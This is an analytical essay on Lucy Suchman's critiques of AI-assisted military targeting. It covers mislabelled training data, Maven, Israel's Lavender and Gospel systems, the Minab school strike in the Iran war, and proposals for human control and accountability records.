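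Engineers commonly test a classifier by holding back some of the labelled images and counting how often the program gives them the same labels. Suppose the labellers marked 100 trucks as belonging to ISIS and were wrong about 40. A program that reproduced every label would score 100 per cent, even though 40 of the trucks it flagged belonged to somebody else. A sharper camera or a better algorithm brings the program closer to the labels but doesn't correct the labellers' mistakes. Engineers call such labels "ground truth", which Suchman contrasted in Munich with what people on the ground know about their own lives.

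The example shows that a high score on labelled images is no evidence that the label is right. It doesn't show that the label is worthless, because with enough captured records or interviews with neighbours, engineers might find that certain visible features predict ownership quite well.

Rare targets cause a different problem. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired Google's parent company, conceded in November 2017 that terrorism is hard for machine learning because it is rare and the algorithms need a lot of data. Rare targets also produce many false alarms, even when every label is correct. If ten of 10,000 trucks belonged to ISIS and a program classified 95 per cent of each kind correctly, it would flag nine or ten of the right trucks and about 500 of the wrong ones. A more accurate program would help with this problem, but not with the bad labels.

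### The reinvention of accuracy

The title of the 2020 article refers to Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of how the United States came to regard its nuclear missiles as accurate even though nobody could test them under realistic conditions. For a missile, accuracy meant landing close to a known installation. Suchman argued that officials had applied the word to counterterrorism, confusing precise aim with correct identification, a problem she had raised in Toronto in 2013. In the article she called the confusion systematic and said it helped the military deny its culpability.

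She supported the charge with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's data on strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. Of the 3,341 people killed, the data listed 52 as high-profile targets, 534 as civilians, another 190 as children, and the remaining 2,565, or 77 per cent, as "other".

Suchman sometimes read too much into these numbers. In an essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books, she described the 52 as the actual targets of the attacks, and she told Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, that identified "bad guys" made up about 2 per cent of the dead. But lower-ranking fighters can also be targets, and some of those classed as "other" may well have been fighters. The figures show how little the public could learn about most of the people killed, but they do not give an error rate. They also predate Maven, so Suchman was making a prediction when she concluded that automated analysis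 "can only serve to exacerbate" such operations. Her prediction depends on the software adopting the categories that analysts already used.

### Work's hypothesis

Work made the best case for target-recognition software in February 2021, at a public meeting of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress had set up the commission to advise on AI, and Work helped lead it. He said that people make mistakes in battle all the time, and that misidentification contributes most to unintended attacks. He argued that if AI identified targets better, fewer civilians and friendly troops would die. He called this an unproven hypothesis, but said it was "a moral imperative to at least pursue" it.

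The argument is hard to reject when stated carefully. If such software could prevent some of these deaths, refusing to investigate it would lead to more deaths.

Manson's account of the early trials partly supports Work. In Somalia the first algorithms examined each frame separately, so the boxes they drew around objects flickered on and off. The algorithms also picked up everything, and the analysts soon stopped using them. After a specialist worked with the analysts to adjust the system, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human had noticed. But Manson told Hendrix that the software remained "extremely shonky for years after that". Developers later trained algorithms to recognise Chinese warships and showed the results on video to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but spray on a lens could make the software lose track of a ship.

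Work's hypothesis is plausible for noticing people and for recognising military hardware. Destroyers are easy to classify as military because civilians don't use them. But finding the person in the bushes did not show whether he was waiting in ambush or hiding in fear. The hypothesis is weakest for fighters who dress and live like their neighbours, the sort of enemy for whom Long wanted activity-based intelligence.

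In Munich, Suchman replied that Work was combining "magical thinking with a leap of faith", because an automated system is limited by the knowledge people put into it. That is too quick, since a program trained on many analysts' labels can do better than one tired analyst, as their random slips partly cancel out. But it will learn any mistake they all make, such as taking a gathering of men for a meeting of militants. Her stronger complaint, in *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"* for Issues in Science and Technology, is that neither the Pentagon nor its allies publish the details outsiders would need to assess such systems, and Work's hypothesis can't justify much while they withhold the results.

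In *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal *International Security*, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay took a more cautious view than Work. They treated AI as an inexpensive way to make predictions. As prediction gets less expensive, they argued, good data and human judgment about what matters become more valuable, so armies that rely on AI will depend more on people. On this account, Maven might estimate how well a truck fits a category, and an officer would decide what to do about it.

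Suchman can't easily dismiss Lindsay, because her 2020 article relies on his study of a special operations task force he had served with in Iraq's Anbar province. He found that the unit's targeting procedures reinforced its narrow view of the place and its preference for "direct action". But her argument about labels suggests a difficulty for the division of labour, because some of the judgment goes into the category before the officer looks at the screen.

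The officer may also have fewer occasions to judge. Drawing on her reporting in 2023 and 2024, Manson described a decision cycle in which people took part at six points. With Maven's later version, computers replaced them at three of those points, and a person only supervised at one. Commanders still made the final decision to strike.

### The commission's premises

The commission published its final report of about 750 pages in March 2021. Suchman responded with an essay for the AI Now Institute on six premises she thought the commission had left unexamined, and discussed them with Hendrix that April. She denied that American security depends on dominance in AI, and thought talk of an arms race with China helps create one. She also objected that the commission treated every weakness of the technology as a reason to spend more on it.

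Schmidt chaired the commission, which included people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. He called its members "a representative team of America", but Suchman saw them as people with an interest in more funding for AI. In the 2017 speech in which he admitted that terrorism was a hard problem, Schmidt had praised Maven without mentioning Google's contract. This doesn't make the commission's conclusions false, but it is a good reason to want evidence from other sources.

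On target recognition, Suchman compared identifying combatants with sorting pictures of cats and dogs. People sort the pictures easily and agree about the results, so a program trained on their answers has consistent labels to learn from. They do not agree in this way about who is a terrorist, and she doubted that more money would change that. This difference does not depend on the state of the technology in 2021. Her remark that "AI is data analytics" is less useful today because it explains little about what current models can do.

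She also answered the argument that drones kill fewer people than carpet bombing would. She said that fewer deaths do not excuse an operation that breaks the law by killing indiscriminately. She is right about unlawful operations, but Work's argument also covers lawful ones, where a commander choosing between two methods ought to care which one kills fewer bystanders.

### Khan's investigation

Later in 2021 the journalist Azmat Khan published an investigation in *The New York Times* that is relevant to this dispute. Suchman said in Munich that Khan and her team analysed more than 1,300 Pentagon "credibility assessments", the military's own reviews of reports that its air strikes had killed civilians. The strikes took place between September 2014 and January 2018, in the war against ISIS. Khan also spent five years investigating on the ground and found far higher death rates than the military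 had acknowledged.

The reviews showed that the military had often failed to detect civilians, and had also failed to investigate at the scene, identify causes or hold anyone accountable. Khan wrote that the system seemed to work "almost by design" to hide the toll of the strikes and legitimise more of them.

People made these mistakes, so the investigation supports Work's premise. Software might even reduce some of them, since a program that detects a figure in the bushes might also detect a child in a doorway. But Khan did not compare analysts with algorithms, so her findings cannot show whether a machine would have done better or worse.

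The evidence supports Suchman on the remedy. To learn from past errors, a program needs accurate records of who was killed, and the military had seldom sent anyone to find out. If engineers trained a program on the military's files, they would teach it that many of these strikes had killed no civilians. For Work's hypothesis to hold, the military would need investigators on the ground before it needed better algorithms, and their findings would help human analysts too.

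## Talks on data-driven targeting in Gaza and Iran, 2022 to 2026

Khan found that the American military's records often left out the civilians it had killed. From 2022, Suchman's talks dealt with plans to connect sensors, files and weapons so closely that software can propose targets in seconds. Such plans make those records matter more. When she lectured on the subject in March 2026, the United States was at war with Iran and was using software to help choose targets.

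### Closed and open worlds

In a conversation with the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, Suchman returned to the contrast she had drawn in Geneva between combat and the closed world of an assembly line. She added the example of Amazon's warehouses, where engineers have arranged the surroundings to suit the robots but people still have to do what the robots can't. She argued that machine learning also works in a closed world, because its programs search for patterns in a fixed collection of data. The signals that armies collect are ambiguous and come from an open world. As machines process these signals faster, people have less time to ask where they came from.

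Suchman gave the lecture "Open worlds and the limits of datafication" in Seattle on 10 May 2022. According to the abstract in the University of Washington's *2022 Distinguished Lecturer Lucy Suchman* (2022), she objected that datasets conflate an image, the category someone gives it, and the thing itself. For example, a phone's signal may be treated as its owner even if he has lent the phone to his cousin.

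"Closed world" also has a political meaning, which Suchman used in a Toronto seminar on 5 November 2025. According to the University of Toronto's *Closed worlds and the constitutive outsides of artificial intelligence* (2025), she took it from the historian Paul Edwards, who used the phrase for America's Cold War ambition to contain and dominate its rival. One of his examples is Operation Igloo White, in which the United States planted sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail during the Vietnam War and directed attacks from a command centre in Thailand. Officials called it a success, but soldiers on the ground were much more pessimistic. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but a government may want to oversee everything even when the world is too complex for its machines.

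### Joint All-Domain Command and Control

Suchman's example of this ambition is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a Pentagon project to connect every military service's sensors and forces in one data network. A satellite might detect a missile launcher, software would work out which aircraft or ship could hit it, and a commander would choose from the options.

In *Imaginaries of omniscience*, Suchman (2022) traced the thinking behind the project to John Boyd, an Air Force fighter pilot who described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A pilot in a dogfight usually knows which aircraft is the enemy. Suchman thought the military had carried Boyd's model over to wars in which most of the work is finding out who the enemy is. Robert Work said in January 2021 that the aim was to make sure "the commander's perceived reality equals actual reality", and that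 AI could help. But the commander's own forces change that reality, for instance when a raid makes new enemies.

The services tested parts of the network in exercises with targets the organisers had chosen beforehand. Such exercises can show how quickly a report gets from a sensor to a gun, but not whether the target was the right one. In April 2021, companies hoping to prepare data for the Pentagon's AI programs asked about its format and volume, and officials replied that they could not yet give that level of detail. Vague answers at an early stage are weak evidence against the finished network. The exercises are a better reason for doubt, because they left out the hardest part of the job, which is identifying the right targets.

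Suchman's most detailed case is a 2009 NATO air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, which the scholar Christiane Wilke reconstructed from transcripts and other documents. Taliban fighters had stolen two fuel trucks, which got stuck on a sandbank, and a crowd had gathered. A German colonel, Georg Klein, was watching grainy video from a bomber. When the bomber left to refuel, he could get more aircraft only by declaring that troops were in contact with the enemy and under imminent threat. He did so, although no troops were there. The pilots who arrived questioned the order repeatedly, but the controller told them that "everybody down there is hostile". The bombs killed more than 100 people, most of them probably civilians.

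The pilots were right to have doubts, but their doubts did not change the outcome. A defender of JADC2 could fairly reply that a shared network would have shown every headquarters that there were no NATO troops near the trucks. An army can reliably track its own soldiers, but not the loyalties of a crowd.

Strike records can also hide mistakes. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Suchman proposed that officials instead presume everyone killed was innocent until they could show otherwise. Her rule would produce errors too, since some of the dead were certainly fighters, but it would give the military a reason to investigate, which the administration's rule did not.

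### Gospel and Lavender

On 3 December 2024, over a year into Israel's war in Gaza, Suchman spoke at a conference on drones in Munich. In the published text, *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, she again distinguished aiming precisely from identifying the target correctly. One of her examples was an aerial photograph that Israel's lawyers showed at the International Court of Justice, where South Africa had accused Israel of genocide. It showed a man they labelled a "terrorist" inside the grounds of a building they labelled "hospital". Forensic Architecture, a London research group, found that the building was a residential block outside the hospital grounds.

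Her main example was a pair of Israeli programs that the journalist Yuval Abraham had described in 2023 and 2024. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) generates targets from surveillance data, and Abraham linked it to the bombing of high-rise homes and public buildings. His sources said commanders had also relaxed their limits on civilian deaths. A former intelligence officer called the result a "mass assassination factory".

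According to the report Suchman relied on, Lavender's developers began with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for features in the surveillance data that correlated with membership. The program then scored everyone in its dataset from 1 to 100 based on those features. Israel's surveillance of Palestinians includes tracking phone locations, using facial recognition at checkpoints and monitoring messages. Lavender marked some 37,000 people as probable militants.

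Somebody has to decide how high any such score must be before a person becomes a suspect. Lowering the threshold flags more militants, but also more of the relatives, neighbours and colleagues whose phones and movements resemble theirs. Even if nine out of ten of the marks were right, the list would still contain 3,700 people who did not belong on it.

The Israeli military denied this account. It told *The Guardian* in April 2024 that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Suchman didn't discuss the denial in Munich.

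The scores, the figure of 37,000 and the account of how well targets were reviewed all come from intelligence officers whom Abraham did not name. Only one of them gave the best-known detail, that a review took about 20 seconds. There is separate evidence that Israel uses software to generate targets. Suchman noted in Issues in Science and Technology that the military had stated on its own website that an AI system produced recommended targets.

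### Twenty seconds

The officer said that he used the 20 seconds to confirm that the person was male, since neither group lets women fight. This check could remove a woman from the list, but not a man whom the program had marked by mistake. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, whereas spending an hour on each would take him about 18 years. An army that wants a steady supply of targets therefore has a strong reason to keep the review short.

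In her chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Suchman reproduces Noel Sharkey's scale of human control over targeting. At one end, a person finds and selects the target. With less control, the person chooses among targets that a program suggests, approves a target that the program has selected, or has a limited time to veto it. At the other end, the program attacks without human involvement. Sharkey thought that approving the program's selection was not enough for meaningful control, but that choosing among its suggestions might be. On the officer's account, Lavender does not meet that standard. If analysts examined every target independently, as the military said, their approval would be a much stronger check.

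Many critics explain weak review by automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer recommends. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at AI Now, said on Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* in August 2026 that this tendency made the line between software that advises and weapons that act alone "pretty superficial in practice". The legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues tested for this bias and found none. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that people in the experiment approved strikes more readily when the information came from an intelligence officer than when it came from a program. The difference disappeared when they received more detailed information.

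One experiment can't establish how officers behave in a war, but Suchman's argument doesn't depend on automation bias. An officer may distrust the program completely and still be unable to find its mistakes in 20 seconds, especially if he sees only the data the program used. Khlaaf gave an example in which review worked. A language model misread the Arabic for "payment" as a reference to a "payload", which put people on an Israeli target list. Somebody caught the error, which required going back to the original words.

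Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back because they could not find or strike everything. If human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year and software finds 50 in a day, that limit disappears, and destruction can grow even if every identification is correct. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany suggest that the law could presume a strike illegal if software helped select the target and the harm to civilians exceeds a fixed threshold.

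In Munich, Suchman quoted an Israeli military spokesman, Daniel Hagari, who had said of the bombing that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy", and concluded that the case for AI had shifted from precision to speed. But Hagari was describing the bombing campaign rather than the targeting software. Shereshevsky concedes that nobody yet knows whether Israel would have bombed Gaza much less without the software.

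### The Iran war and the Texas lecture

Suchman lectured by video to a doctoral seminar at the University of Texas on 10 March 2026, ten days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. According to UT Austin iSchool's *Guest Lecturer Dr. Lucy Suchman Warns of Risks of AI* (2026), she updated her 2022 article to include the war, the bombing of a school in Minab, and a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. She worried that armies would hand responsibility for killing to machines, or use AI as cover for it.

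The project that Google had abandoned had by now become the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. It combines streams of intelligence and takes an officer from finding a target to approving a strike in a series of clicks. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that American officials said they had used it to pick out the most important targets and help choose the weapons. Klonick, Feldstein and Patja (2026) discuss in *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think* a count of 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes.

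That figure doesn't measure how many of the targets were correct. Steve Feldstein, who studies military technology at the Carnegie Endowment, said in the same discussion that during Maven's development, the success rates of recognition models fell from 70 per cent in places like Afghanistan to below 30 per cent in the forests of the Philippines. This fits Suchman's contrast between closed and open worlds, although developers can retrain a model for new terrain. Maven has also been less accurate than human analysts. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, public since 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for the analysts.

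### Minab

Better recognition would probably not have saved the school. Two Tomahawk missiles hit it on 28 February, the first day of the war. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to more than 180, most of them children. The Texas account, from April, still left open whether American forces were responsible or had used AI. But Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) had reported the day after Suchman's lecture that the Pentagon's inquiry pointed to an American missile, and officials later told *The New York Times* that the inquiry had found the United States responsible.

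The role of AI took longer to emerge. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said that people had relied on outdated information. In September, Bloomberg described the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarised the review's findings, but its headline overstates them, since the review also blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

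According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, the military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military database.

The missiles went where their crews sent them, but the file was wrong. A target database is a closed world that someone has to keep up to date, and nobody had. Khan had found similar failures in strikes from before Maven was widely used. Writers at Lawfare blamed a lack of institutional commitment, arguing that the military already had the means to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm. They thought that bad data had probably caused the strike, and that AI lets bad data do harm faster and on a larger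 scale.

The reporting also gives Suchman some support. Officials said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was responsible neither for the underlying data nor for finding gaps in it. This left a gap in responsibility between two organisations, each of which could blame the other, rather than transferring responsibility to a machine. The software made that gap harder to notice. This account describes the danger better than Suchman does, and it is compatible with what Lawfare's writers say about organisational failure.

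This evidence also does not show that software proposed the school as a target. Khlaaf said in August that it was still unclear whether it had, and the criticism in September was that staff had relied on Maven to check the file.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Suchman had complained in Munich that human failures always become a reason for more automation. Using more AI is sensible in this case, because a program that compares old and new satellite images might well detect a football pitch. But its warning would help only if someone acted on it, and nobody acted on the analyst's note.

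### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suchman told the Texas students that Anthropic's rules forbade using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that companies could not decide how the military used their technology, and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation for suppliers it considers a danger to its systems.

Despite the dispute, the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in the war. Claude ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In August, Khlaaf said that the Pentagon had confirmed this use of Claude for targeting. A ban on fully autonomous weapons still allows it because, in the words of Central Command's Admiral Brad Cooper, "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Anthropic's rule about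 weapons applied to the decision to fire, but Suchman had been arguing since 2018 that much of the decision is made earlier, when a person or a system adds a name or a building to the target list.

### "Il/legal War"

Suchman took this reasoning further in "Il/legal War", her 2025 chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*. She suggested that if control over a weapon depends on the arrangement around it, then it involves more people than the operator. Commanders decide how to use the weapon, and governments decide whether to go to war. She proposed that meaningful human control should include citizens' control over wars fought in their name. It might even require refusing to use any weapon in an illegal war.

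Her case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, saw a memo in which an American official asked for help spying on UN delegates to help win Security Council support for the war. Gun leaked it, and *The Observer* published the story on 2 March. When a police officer reminded her that she worked for the government, she replied, "I work for the British people." The invasion went ahead despite enormous protests. Prosecutors charged Gun with breaking the Official Secrets Act, then dropped the case in 2004 after her lawyer threatened to use it to examine whether the war was legal.

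This story involves no autonomous weapons. By this point Suchman is objecting to war, or at least to how governments start wars, and automation is only one of the things that make wars easier to fight. She would still object to an unlawful war even if Lavender were perfectly accurate and every name received an hour's review. Readers who think some wars are justified can reject this conclusion and still accept her arguments about identification and review. She also supports narrower measures, calling arms control essential and the demand for meaningful human control vital.

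Iraq is also an awkward example of missing democratic control, because Congress authorised the use of force in October 2002 and the House of Commons voted for the invasion on 18 March 2003. Suchman can answer that the legislators had false evidence about Iraq's weapons, and that people cannot control a decision if their government misleads them about the reasons for it. Minab raises the same difficulty. The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. But Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that in October advisers to the defence secretary told staff the report would stay closed until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest, so voters would choose a new Congress without it.

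A weapons treaty could do little to enact the widest version of her proposal. The law of armed conflict is designed to bind both sides equally, whoever started the war. If a soldier's duties depended on whether his country's cause was lawful, each government would declare its own cause lawful and its enemy's protections void. The UN Charter governs the decision to go to war, and the CCW has no power over that decision.

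The CCW's members could still adopt a narrower version that requires states to record the evidence for each target, the date of that evidence, who approved the strike and how long the review took, and to publish their investigations of civilian deaths. If these requirements had covered advisory software such as Maven, they would also have applied to the strike on Minab. Legislators could then examine the records and investigations instead of relying only on a general's assurance that a human made the decision, although they could still vote for an unlawful war knowing all the facts.
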